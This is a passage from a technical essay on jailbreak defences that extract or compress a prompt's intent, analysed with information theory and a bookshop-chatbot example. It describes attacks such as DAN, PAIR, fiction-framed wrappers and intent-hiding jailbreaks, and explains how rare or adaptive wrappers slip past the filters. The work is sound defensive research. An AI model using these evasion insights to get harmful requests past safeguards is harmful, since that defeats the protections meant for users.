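The idea risks explaining too much, because anyone can describe any successful defence, after the fact, as having made information more usable. It needs a testable prediction, and it does make a firm one. A summary unrelated to the prompt shouldn't help, because it carries no usable information for any reader.

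### What happens when the stated intention is wrong

Intention Analysis first prompts the model to state the intention behind a request "with a focus on safety, ethics, and legality". In a second turn, the model answers after a reminder to keep to its own restrictions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some or all of the stated intentions with a placeholder or random tokens. The attack success rate rose as they replaced more intentions, but it stayed below 10% on DAN even when they replaced all of them. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks from online communities, which succeeded 48% of the time against Vicuna-7B without a defense.

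So the content of the summary helps, but much of the protection comes from something else. Zhang and colleagues credit the format of the exchange, by analogy with findings that worked examples in a prompt still help when their labels are wrong. The safety wording may also contribute. It is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one, but it can make the model respond differently to all of them by changing, in Xu's terms, the rule instead of the input.

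A safety reminder on its own is much less effective. Self-Reminder, which puts one in the system prompt, cut the success rate of the DAN jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B from 48.4% to 41.3%, while Intention Analysis cut it to 3.4%. The stated intention is not the only difference between the two methods, since Self-Reminder places its text before the jailbreak and Intention Analysis places its final text after it.

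Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention Vicuna-13B gives each part of its input. Intention Analysis reduces attention to the jailbreak. The drop already appears in the first turn, when the model has been told to look for an intention but hasn't yet stated one, which again suggests that the instruction is responsible.

Other results suggest that the content of the summary matters. Zhang and colleagues tried a version in which the model considers the intention and answers in a single turn, without having to write the intention down. On a set of jailbreaks called SAP200, the attack success rate for Vicuna-13B was 1.1% with either one turn or two. For the weaker ChatGLM-6B, it was 39.0% with one turn and 6.1% with two, compared with 45.8% with no defence. Chen and colleagues also found that two turns worked better on newer models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the PAIR attack succeeded 19.7%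 of the time with one turn and 5.0% with two, and the two-turn version did better against all six attacks they tried. We'd expect this if writing out the intention makes a request easier for the model to judge. However, the second turn also adds a second reminder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the intention out.

The choice of model to write the intention hardly matters. When Vicuna-7B used intentions written by Vicuna-13B instead of its own, the attack success rate fell from 2.9% to 1.9% on DAN and rose from 0.3% to 0.6% on SAP200. Either the smaller model already identifies the intent behind jailbreaks well enough, or the wording of the intention matters little.

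Zhang and colleagues report that most models recognised the intention behind more than 90% of the SAP200 jailbreaks. They counted a success when the reply began with the required words, "The essential intention of the query is". They found that models which began this way went on to identify the intention, but the count itself measures only whether the model followed the format. MPT-30B-Chat passed this test nearly every time and still gave harmful responses in 19.3% of cases, so recognising the intention, by this measure, wasn't always enough to prevent them.

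SecurityLingua avoids one of these confounds because its added line describes the request without a safety reminder. It therefore offers better evidence that the line's content matters, but Li and colleagues didn't test a wrong summary. Someone could pair each jailbreak with the summary of a different prompt, once a harmless one and once a harmful one. If the attacks still failed with harmless summaries, the extra line would be working by disrupting the attack. If they failed only with harmful summaries, the model might be reacting to an alarming sentence in the system prompt, regardless of what the user had asked.

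### Training a model to state the intention

Intent-FT, Yeo and colleagues' training method, needs only 100 jailbreaks and 500 benign instructions. A teacher model is given each jailbreak and the plain request behind it, and writes out how one leads to the other. The protected model then learns to produce this reasoning before refusing. For benign instructions, it learns to state the intention and answer normally. In use, a marker at the end of each prompt cues the model to state the intention first.

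The table gives PAIR's success rates. The safety training in the fourth column used plain harmful requests with refusals, and no stated intentions.

| Model | No defence | Intention Analysis | Safety training | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 32% | 98% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 89% | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 60% | 96% | 40% |

Yeo and colleagues' jailbreak rates are much higher than the 5.0% Chen and colleagues reported for Llama with the two-turn version of Intention Analysis. Yeo and colleagues had a stronger model write up to 45 PAIR attempts at each request, and counted the request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. For GPT-4.1-mini, they used the one-turn version of Intention Analysis to save money.

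The gap between Llama and Qwen under Intention Analysis fits the idea of usable information, since both models received the same instructions. In one printed example, Qwen describes the intention as research for a novel, which is the purpose the wrapper claims, and then complies. Such a summary adds little that the model could use. After being trained to look for the intention behind the wrapper, Qwen did almost as well as Llama.

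Ordinary safety training didn't help at all, so extra examples of refusing can't explain the improvement by themselves. But Intent-FT differed from that training in two ways, because it used jailbreaks and also included reasoning about intention. Training the model to refuse 100 wrapped requests might have been enough without that reasoning. A better control would train a model on the same jailbreaks and refusals but leave out the reasoning.

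Yeo and colleagues varied the number of jailbreaks in the training set for Llama. With none, the model still learned to state intentions for benign instructions, but it remained highly vulnerable. About 60 jailbreaks were enough for a robust defence. These results count against the view that the format provides most of the protection.

They also measured how the defences affect harmless users more directly than Li and colleagues did. On 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam, Intention Analysis made the models refuse more often, and Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refuse less often than with no defence. These questions are short, so they test whether a model misreads a word, not how it handles a story.

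In a further experiment, close to SecurityLingua's setup, Yeo and colleagues gave untrained models PAIR prompts that had already jailbroken them, along with intentions written by the trained models. The intentions stopped nearly all of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and many on Llama, but helped Qwen much less.

Because the researchers had selected prompts that worked, almost any added text would have stopped some of them. This selection can't explain why Qwen benefited so little, and the quality of the intentions can't either, since text from the same sources helped the other two models. Yeo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training was weaker, but all three models refused every harmful request when asked directly. Qwen can evidently detect a plain harmful request presented alone, yet it still complies when a statement of that request appears next to the jailbreak.

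This is a problem for any account based only on what the model can work out. The model had the evidence in readable form, but the wrapper outweighed it. For a model like Qwen, replacing the prompt with the intention might work where adding the intention doesn't, though it would still discard context that matters for some people's requests. Asking Qwen to judge the request before answering would help show whether it fails to recognize the harm or recognizes it and complies anyway. In the second case, more usable information about harm would help little.

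### Intent extraction in 2026

The clearest support for usable information comes from SENTINEL. Chen and colleagues used the model's refusal direction to score the harmfulness of both the full text and the text SENTINEL selects. With the full text, many jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B scored no higher than harmless prompts. With the selected text, the jailbreaks scored clearly higher, while the scores of harmless and borderline prompts hardly changed. The classifier here is a fixed, very simple rule that compares one number with a threshold. The selected text can't contain more Shannon information than the full text, but it let this rule separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

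Chen and colleagues also examined where these texts fall in the model's internal representations. Full jailbreaks formed a separate cluster, far from both the harmful and the harmless prompts that the model had learned to tell apart. The words selected from jailbreaks landed mostly among the harmful prompts, and those from borderline questions mostly among the harmless ones. This gives some support to the idea of the model as a limited reader. Safety training taught it how to handle plain requests, and extraction makes an unfamiliar prompt resemble one.

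The extractor's choice of what to treat as the request still matters. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) compares two extractors on a prompt that asks a chatbot to act as a "repeater" and repeat a claim about abolishing all borders. A plain extractor gives the intent as achieving global unity by abolishing borders, which leaves out what the chatbot is asked to do. A trained extractor, called Guardrail Advisor, includes that task by giving the intent as reinforcing the view through repetition.

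*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses the gap between a prompt and its plain version as a warning sign. The system rewrites each prompt five times to make the request more direct, and four language models score the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10. It blocks the prompt if any version's average score is 6 or more, and passes it on unchanged if every version's average is below 3. For prompts in between, it adds a warning and sends the target model the riskiest rewrite if the rewrites score higher on average than the original, or the original if they don't.

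Across three attacks, the system stopped 91% of attempts on a version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards and all attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a hard set of borderline but harmless questions, the two models refused 8% and 12%, about two percentage points more than without the defence.

An ideal scorer would give a prompt and its rewrite the same score if the rewrite had lost nothing relevant. If the rewrite scores as more harmful, the wrapper may have hidden harm that the rewrite made easier to see, or the rewrite may have dropped a genuine reason to think the request harmless. A research purpose or a fictional setting may be a disguise in one prompt and an essential part of the request in another, and the scores alone don't show which it is.

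## When harm depends on the request and the wrapper together

So far, the bookshop's chatbot has had to keep the murderer's name secret whatever reason a customer gave, so the request alone determined the right response. Suppose the shop now lets the chatbot name the murderer to a customer who has finished the novel, but not to one who plans to spoil it for other people. The chatbot then needs the customer's reason, which is part of the wrapper, to respond correctly. This is entanglement, in which harm depends on the request and the wrapper together.

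### A dual-use request

A dual-use request can serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Suppose half the customers ask who the murderer is, which is now a dual-use request, and half ask whether the novel is in stock. Independently of the request, in half the wrappers the customer mentions a plan to spoil the novel for a reading group, and in the other half the customer mentions having finished it.

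| Request | Customer has finished the novel | Customer plans to spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in stock? | Harmless | Harmless |
| Who is the murderer? | Harmless | Harmful |

Let Y be the harm label. One prompt in four is harmful, so

H(Y) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂(4/3) = 0.81 bits.

A question about stock is always harmless and leaves no uncertainty. A question about the murderer is harmful half the time and leaves 1 bit. Therefore

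H(Y|R) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.50

I(R;Y) = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31

I(Y;W|R) = 0.50 − 0 = 0.50.

The request alone provides 0.31 bits, and dropping the wrapper loses the other 0.50. A chatbot that receives only "Who is the murderer?" can't distinguish people who have finished the novel from people who want to spoil it, so it has to either refuse both groups or help both.

If only one wrapper in 100 mentions a plan to spoil the novel, the loss falls to 0.04 bits. But the label then contains only 0.045 bits, so the loss is nearly nine tenths of the total, up from about six tenths.

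The information bottleneck handles this case correctly. In the even split described earlier, suppose a compressor can only keep or drop each part whole. The objective it minimizes is 2 − 0.81β for the full prompt, 1 − 0.31β for either part alone and 0 for a blank. The blank is best until β reaches about 2.5, and the full prompt is best after that. The request alone is not the best summary at any β. A compressor that can write any summary does better still by passing on the harm label, but it has to read the wrapper to work out the label.

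### Exclusive-or and synergy

The request was at least some help in the dual-use case. Now suppose the shop sells two detective novels, one set in a castle and one in a harbour, and every customer has finished exactly one of them. Each customer asks for the ending of one novel, and the wrapper mentions which one they have finished. All four combinations are equally common. Giving away an ending is harmful when the customer hasn't finished that novel.

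This is the exclusive-or case, which has the same structure as the two coins that had to match, so I(R;Y) and I(W;Y) are both 0 but I(Y;W|R) is 1 bit. An intention summary that reads "The user wants the ending of the castle novel" would be accurate but would not help predict harm.

Synergy is information that two sources provide only in combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to measure it, called partial information decomposition. They divide the information that two sources give about a target into a redundant part, which either source provides, a part unique to each source, and a synergistic part. For a prompt,

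I(R;Y) = redundant + unique to the request

I(Y;W|R) = unique to the wrapper + synergy.

In the exclusive-or case, the whole bit is synergy. The dual-use case is less clear because these equations don't determine all four parts unless one is defined separately. For each value of the label, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, and they define redundancy as the average of these minimums. The request and the wrapper play symmetrical roles here, so the two amounts are always equal and all 0.31 bits count as redundant. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy for this pattern. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) instead argues that independent sources can't be redundant, which makes 0.31 bits unique to each source and leaves 0.19 bits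 of synergy.

Researchers haven't settled on one measure. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that some of the properties people want from such a measure are incompatible, and conclude that no measure is best for every purpose. A developer deciding whether to drop the wrapper doesn't need to choose one, because the loss is the wrapper's unique part plus the synergy, and this sum is 0.50 under both definitions (0 + 0.50 under one, 0.31 + 0.19 under the other).

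### What fails is the shortcut

A bottleneck over whole prompts would keep these wrappers, or at least the relevant detail in them, if β is high enough. The information bottleneck principle therefore still holds when harm depends on the request and the wrapper together. A compressor designed as if the wrapper never matters assumes I(Y;W|R) = 0 without checking it, and that assumption fails here.

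Another shortcut is to filter words or phrases by how well each one predicts harm on its own, which fails in some cases but not all. In the dual-use case, "murderer" and "spoil" each provide 0.31 bits about harm, so the filter could well keep both. In the exclusive-or case, "castle" and "finished the harbour novel" each provide 0 bits, so the filter would delete both.

Work on models that read both images and text shows the same difference. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used examples such as a photograph of spoiled food, where asking how to serve the food is unsafe but asking for a description is not. They built 600 groups of four by combining a safe and a hazardous scene with two kinds of request, so that one combination in each group was unsafe. This is the dual-use case with a scene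 as the wrapper, and knowing the scene likewise leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the label.

A rule that uses only the scene or only the request can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups. A linear classifier using the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 95.8%. When the model processed the image and text separately and the classifier received both results, the figure was 93.0%. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues conclude that most of the signal doesn't require the image and text to interact inside the model.

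In the dual-use pattern, a score that adds one point for a risky request and one for a risky scene reaches two only for the unsafe combination. No such sum works for exclusive-or, because the scores of the two harmful combinations always add up to the same total as the scores of the two harmless ones, which means no threshold can separate them. A classifier that does well on the dual-use pattern might therefore fail badly on exclusive-or. A compressor has to pass on both parts of the evidence, but it doesn't have to combine them.

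### Can a context-aware encoder escape?

SecurityLingua's encoder decides on each word separately, but it can use the surrounding text, so it could learn to keep "finished the harbour novel" only when the prompt also asks for an ending. Because its masks aren't random, an accurate enough encoder could in principle reliably keep both phrases whenever they fit into the same 512-token chunk. IBProtector is less dependable because its masks are drawn at random and can still keep one phrase while dropping the other.

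Deciding separately whether to keep each detail causes problems when the encoder is unsure. Suppose a customer gives three details, any one of which is enough to show that she has finished the novel. If annotators keep one at random, the encoder learns to score each at about one third. All three scores fall below the threshold of 0.5, so the summary loses the fact that made her request legitimate.

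The labels are the larger obstacle, because if the labelled intention doesn't include a customer's reason, a more accurate encoder will drop that reason more reliably.

A developer could instead label a phrase "preserve" if deleting it changes the right response. This works for both bookshop examples above, but it fails when a prompt gives the same reason twice. Deleting either mention alone doesn't change the right response, so both are labeled "discard". The developer would need to test combinations of deletions, which grow very quickly in number as phrases are added.

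### Where entanglement occurs

**Context can determine whether a request is legitimate.** *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that context strongly affects whether people judge a query safe to answer. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark has 450 queries, each paired with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pair. The paper also found notable mismatches between these judgments and models' responses, particularly for commercial models in safe contexts.

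*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a compressor could lose by deleting the user's purpose. The researchers took 398 queries that looked harmful but had a benign purpose, such as a question about impersonating a public figure from someone taking a marketing course. For each query, they listed harmless information that would meet the user's need. Given the query alone, 14 models covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the prompt also stated the purpose, they covered between 25.1% and 72.1%, and every model's coverage was at least 1.9 times as high. GPT-5-mini went from 37.6% to 72.1%, while its harmfulness score rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 on a five-point scale.

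Some of that improvement probably has nothing to do with refusals. A stated purpose also helps the model choose useful facts, so even a model that never refused would cover more of the checklist. A compressor that deletes the purpose loses this benefit as well as the reduction in refusals.

Sometimes whether a request is harmful depends on a fact outside the prompt. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks such as paying an invoice. Each task came in two versions with the same request, but company records permitted the action in only one of them. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of 100 tasks. A summary of the request alone can't distinguish the two versions, because the request is the same in both. But a compressor could make matters worse by dropping a name or claimed role that the agent needs to look up the right record.

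Only 9.3% of the violations in the forbidden versions were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. Most came from opening protected records before checking whether this was allowed. In a separate set of 12 tasks that restricted access to records, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results. The share of tasks handled correctly in both versions rose from 30.6–86.1% across the models to 97.2–100%. A summary added to a prompt might therefore help more if it also named the fact that permission depends on. This could be tested on the 300 pairs of situations in *SameFact* (2026). In each pair, the proposed action is identical and a single fact, such as an authorisation or the user's consent, makes it safe or unsafe.

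**Several phrases together can imply an intention that none of them states.** The pawn-shop prompt was one example. Farzam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write scenarios that lead to a goal without stating it, so many of the prompts in their corpus are probably like this too.

Suppose a prompt is harmful only if it contains three particular phrases, and each appears independently in half of all prompts. Then one prompt in eight is harmful, and the harm label has an entropy of 0.54 bits. Each phrase alone provides only 0.14 bits about the label, but it provides 0.25 bits when the other two are already known. Scoring the phrases separately therefore gives each one little more than half the score it would get if the other two were taken into account.

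**When a prompt is figurative or encoded, the wrapper can carry part of the request's meaning.** A customer might call the murderer "the guest of honour" throughout a message and explain the nickname only in the first line. If a compressor drops that line as small talk, the rest reads as a question about a party, and nobody can work out the actual request. A perfect cipher is the extreme case because neither the message nor the key reveals anything alone, as in the exclusive-or case.

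**A user can reveal their intention over several turns.** In *DailySafe* (2026), a user pursues an ordinary task over several messages, and a fact from an earlier message can determine whether the next step is safe. Its matched tests change that fact but keep the final request and all the images the same. According to *DailySafe*, an older benchmark, MTMCS-Bench, changes the user's earlier intention instead. In either test, a compressor that received only the final message would produce the same summary for the safe and unsafe versions.

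Zheng and colleagues also simulated longer conversations. When users explained their purpose in a later message, GPT-OSS-120B covered 52.5% of the checklist by the end, compared with 15.3% when they only pushed back, rephrased the question or made small talk. The later explanation helped honest users a great deal, but it also raised harmfulness, with the worst reply in each conversation averaging 2.7 instead of 1.9.

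### Tests that one part can solve

A benchmark meant to test combinations can fail to do so. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues examined five public benchmarks of images paired with requests and found that the image alone helped predict the label in all five. In one, MSSBench, each of the 578 images appears with several requests, but all the requests for a given image have the same label, so a compressor could delete every request without losing any information about the label.

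They tried to fix this by pairing each of 198 images with both a harmless and a harmful request, so that the image didn't help tell the two apart. But the text alone was then enough to do so. A classifier that saw a blank grey picture instead of each photograph scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one about 96% of the time.

Their check for such shortcuts applies the discard rule in both directions. A benchmark tests a combination only if I(Y;W|R) and I(Y;R|W) are both above zero. CASE-Bench meets the first condition, because each query comes with both a safe and an unsafe context. It may not meet the second, since the context alone might be enough to predict the label. In that case, the benchmark would still expose a compressor that always drops the context, but it wouldn't show that a model had combined the context with the query. *MCBench* (2026) aims for a stricter design by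 asking a language model to write pairs of safe and unsafe scenarios that can be told apart only by combining sights, sounds and speech.

### Separating goal from framing

Farzam and colleagues tried to separate the request from the wrapper inside the model instead of in the text. They built GoalFrameBench, a corpus of 6,269 prompts, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite existing prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. They also included each goal as a plain request.

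They then trained a module, ReDAct, that reads a language model's activations and produces two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training makes the goal lists more alike for prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and the framing lists more alike for prompts that share a framing. A penalty discourages the two lists from overlapping, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original activations from both lists, so that the module can't just discard information.

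The separation is only partial. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in each list the goal and the framing account for.

| Model | Goal list, by goal | Goal list, by framing | Framing list, by goal | Framing list, by framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
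| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Each list is more strongly associated with its own factor than with the other, but the difference is small for framing. On Llama-3-8B, the framing list's association is 0.22 with framing and 0.18 with the goal.

Farzam and colleagues argue that completely separating a prompt's goal from its framing is neither desirable nor possible. They consider it undesirable because it could remove signals about how goal and framing interact, which a safety check may need. This fits the dual-use case, where the chatbot relies on those signals to recognize that it should refuse. They consider complete separation impossible because many goals and framings don't make sense together, so a realistic prompt's framing always gives some hint of its goal.

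That second argument is less convincing as a claim about their penalty. The penalty measures whether the two lists point in similar directions, but lists that point in completely different directions can still help predict each other. A link between goal and framing is also not the same as entanglement, because in the dual-use case harm depends on both the request and the wrapper even though the two are independent.

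### Detecting an attack from its framing

Farzam and colleagues used the framing list to build a jailbreak detector, FrameShield. It learns what the framing list normally looks like from about 1,200 benign prompts, then flags any prompt that is more unusual than 95% of them. Its accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 across eight models when it used the layer that best separated a sample of harmful prompts from benign ones. A simpler version that always used the last layer scored between 0.58 and 0.82, and JBShield, an earlier detector, scored between 0.59 and 0.75.

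An intention summary can therefore drop words that are evidence of an attack. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks and the detector made both kinds of error equally often, an accuracy of 0.74 would correspond to 0.17 bits of information about the label, and 0.94 to 0.67 bits. That is a lot to discard if the compressor sometimes misreads the request.

But FrameShield probably doesn't detect attacks from framing alone, because its framing list also contains a good deal of information about the goal. A cleaner test would pair harmful and benign goals in exactly the same framing. A detector that used only the framing would be right half the time on these pairs, so any higher accuracy would have to come from the goal.

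The corpus is another reason for caution, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of the prompts and the detector may have learned patterns in that model's writing that human attackers don't share. Some prompts are also plain requests with no story, which are easy to tell apart from a jailbreak's story. Farzam and colleagues did not release the full corpus with the paper, so it is hard for others to check either concern.

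Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) offer some independent support in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, where they also found that jailbreaks and benign prompts produce different activation patterns. In a version of Llama 3.1 without its usual safeguards, skipping the layers where the jailbreak pattern was strongest blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. However, these patterns could reflect the request as well as the wrapper, so they don't show how much the wrapper contributes.

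### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

GoalFrameBench also contains benign goals in jailbreak-like framings. In one prompt, a novelist wants a scene in which colleagues discuss how to get home safely after drinking. In another, the user wants advice for a film script on protecting creative work from piracy. Both prompts include an assurance that the request is for fiction, as jailbreaks often do. Dropping the wrapper helps these users because a detector that relied on the framing would treat their prompts as suspicious, while an intention summary would show that the requests are harmless.

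For the customer who has finished the novel, by contrast, the wrapper makes the request acceptable. A rule that always drops the wrapper therefore fails this customer, but the rule also can't treat every story as suspicious without failing the novelist.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) show how much a detector's apparent skill can depend on which harmless prompts it is tested on. They measured the uncertainty of next-word predictions from a model's middle layers, and whether that uncertainty rose or fell during a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, a score based on this trend ranked a harmful prompt above an ordinary harmless one 94% of the time. When the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful requests, the figure fell to 35%, which is worse than chance. Results on Qwen3-8B were almost identical, and on Gemma-7B the figure fell from 76% to 44%.

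Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They took their harmful prompts from standard collections and did not check whether the prompts got a model to comply, so the experiment isn't a direct test of jailbreak wrappers. It does show why a developer who wants to use the wrapper as evidence should test the detector on unusual but harmless prompts from novelists and others, rather than on ordinary chat, which is too easy a comparison.

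## When attackers choose the wrapper

A developer can choose which harmless prompts to test a defence on, but not which harmful prompts attackers will send. The calculations so far have averaged over a fixed population of bookshop customers. A summary is sufficient only for the distribution it was fitted to, and attackers change that distribution by writing new prompts.

### New prompts and rare prompts

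The shop in the earlier example lets its chatbot name the murderer to customers who have finished the novel. If everyone who asks for the name in the training data has finished the novel, the customer's reason makes no difference to the right response, so I(Y;W|R) = 0 and the compressor learns to drop the reason. Later, people who want to spoil the novel discover the chatbot and come to account for half of the murderer questions. The reason now gives 1 bit of information about the right response to each of those questions. The mix of prompts has changed, but the right response to any given prompt is the same as before.

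An exactly sufficient summary can fail only on prompts that had zero probability in training, like the spoilers' messages in this example. Among all other prompts, it groups two together only if they have the same right responses, so it stays sufficient even if attackers make some of them more common. Real compressors are approximately sufficient at best, and a change in frequencies alone can make them fail.

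Results can depend heavily on the choice of prompts even without an attacker. When Nguyen and Lin compressed harmful requests before sending them to Llama-3.1-8B, its refusal rate fell by 59.6 percentage points on their own set of requests, 36.5 on HarmBench and 23.3 on AdvBench, another standard set.

### How an average hides a failure

Information loss is an average over prompts, so a rare wrapper can matter a great deal and barely affect it. Suppose one type of wrapper makes up 0.1% of prompts. The summary loses everything about the harm label for these prompts and is perfect for the rest. If the summary still shows which type of wrapper the prompt had, the average loss is at most

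0.001 × 1 = 0.001 bits,

because a yes-or-no label holds at most 1 bit. For this type of wrapper, though, the chatbot can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it has to refuse them all or answer them all.

The failure is harder to contain if the summary also hides the type of wrapper. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, both in the rare wrapper and elsewhere, and the summary makes every prompt in the rare wrapper look harmless. About 99.9% of the prompts that look harmless really are, so the chatbot answers them all, including every harmful prompt in the rare wrapper. The average loss is still only 0.006 bits, and no other mix of labels could raise it above about 0.012 bits.

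One harmful prompt in 1,000 uses the rare wrapper, so a test on the original mix would put the attack success rate at 0.1%. If all the attackers switch to that wrapper, the rate rises to 100% without any change to the compressor. A developer might never have seen the wrapper, since a random sample of 1,200 prompts, the size of IBProtector's training set, would miss it 30% of the time.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) extends the bottleneck so that a developer can score a summary by the loss from the decisions it leads to. Penalising a missed jailbreak 1,000 times as heavily as a needless refusal would strengthen the compressor's incentive to keep the detail that reveals the attack. But the score is an average over a distribution assumed to be known, so a wrapper that never occurs in that distribution has no effect on the score, however large the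 penalty.

### Guarantees for the worst case

The alternative is to plan for the worst distribution that might occur. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write this goal as

min over f of max over e of R^e(f),

where f is a prediction rule, e is an environment with its own distribution, and R^e(f) is the rule's average error there.

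The rule that works best on average can differ from the one that works best in the worst case. In the earlier example, the wrapper rule predicted harm from the presence of a story and was right 90% of the time, while the compressor's reading of the request was right 80% of the time. If attackers stop using stories, the wrapper rule misses all their requests, but the reading still catches 80% of them, provided its errors don't depend on the wrapper.

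This gives a second reason to discard a wrapper, besides saving bits. Ahuja and colleagues describe an image classifier that told cows from camels by the colour of the background, such as green pasture, which can change while the animal stays the same. They combine the bottleneck with a search for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. For linear models, they prove that this combination can succeed under changes of distribution where the search alone fails. The proof doesn't help when harm is entangled with the wrapper, because the wrapper then helps determine the label.

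Every such guarantee needs a limit on what can change. Ahuja and colleagues note that without one, no method can get the worst-case error below 100%, because there could always be an environment where each label is the opposite of the rule's prediction. Attackers can't create such an environment, since they don't decide which prompts are harmful. But in linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the features that determine the label cover the same range in training as afterwards. For the bookshop, this would mean training on every kind of request customers might later make.

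*On Distributionally Robust Lossy Source Coding* (2025) studies compression when the true distribution may be any within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of a nominal one. The same measure can show how far an attacker's prompts are from the training distribution. An attacker who sends only prompts of the rare type, in their usual proportions, is log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits away. A guarantee that covers every distribution within that divergence must also cover an attacker who does the same with any other type that makes up at least 0.1% of training prompts. If an attacker's prompts had zero probability in training, the divergence is infinite and no guarantee of this kind covers them.

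Researchers have also built robust versions of the bottleneck, mostly to resist small changes to the input. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) penalises sensitive features. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, explains that the penalty is the Fisher information, which is large when a slight change in the input greatly alters the distribution of the features. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (2021) trains against a worst-case opponent. *InfoBERT* (2020) applies the idea to language models and bounds how much information about the target an attack can remove. None of these methods is a prompt compressor, and an attacker who replaces one wrapper story with another makes more than a small change to the input.

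*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) concluded that earlier work had also overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models. It found evidence of gradient obfuscation, in which a model's gradients misdirect the attacker's search but the weakness remains.

*Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (2020) shows that finding the best classifier against a constrained opponent is equivalent to finding the best way to hide information from a classifier. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) find that an attacker can make harmful intent statistically inconspicuous while preserving the request, though models then answer it somewhat less fully.

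### Lost information as a warning

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case result that doesn't depend on how common a prompt is. If two prompts have the same summary but differ in something relevant to harm, no program that reads only the summary is guaranteed to recover that detail for both.

Their defence uses such losses as a warning sign. One component turns the prompt into a structured representation, a second rebuilds the prompt from only that representation, and a third checks whether anything important was lost. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B running the defence, the success rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0% for a set of standard jailbreaks and from 15.2% to 0.1% for attacks disguised as code.

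The system wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of borderline questions. These rates are low, but neither set of prompts focuses on long, harmless fiction, such as a novelist's scene, which could lose details when the system rebuilds it.

### IBProtector on unfamiliar attacks

Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector against AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM, three attacks it was not trained on. On Vicuna, it cut their combined success rate from 88.6% (164 of 185 prompts) to 18.9% (35 prompts). On Llama-2, the rate fell from 29.0% (40 of 138 prompts) to 0.7% (1 prompt).

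The protection therefore extends beyond the two attacks in the training data. It also seems to involve more than randomly damaging the prompt, since RA-LLM, which deletes random tokens, still let through 54.1% of these prompts on Vicuna. Semantic Smoothing, which had almost matched IBProtector against PAIR, let through 49.2%.

The new attacks may not have been very far from the training data, though. The PAIR prompts succeeded 62.5% of the time against Vicuna fine-tuned on the same 1,200 prompts as IBProtector, but the new attacks succeeded only 26.8% of the time. GPT-4 also rated Vicuna's responses slightly less harmful with fine-tuning than with IBProtector, 1.77 against 1.85 on the five-point scale.

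The prompts came from a published collection, so their creators had not adjusted them to IBProtector. This test shows how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks, but not how it handles an attacker who responds to it.

### IBProtector when the attack adapts

Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR against the defended models, letting it revise its prompts after each failure. They used 50 harmful requests, with up to 20 rounds per request and three variations per round. The table compares the results with those for the fixed PAIR prompts.

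| Defence | Fixed PAIR, Vicuna | Adaptive PAIR, Vicuna | Fixed PAIR, Llama-2 | Adaptive PAIR, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 92% | 67.5% | 52% |
| SmoothLLM | 68.3% | 96% | 43.3% | 52% |
| RA-LLM | 34.2% | 90% | 40.0% | 58% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 20.0% | 86% | 40.8% | 44% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 52% | 16.7% | 36% |

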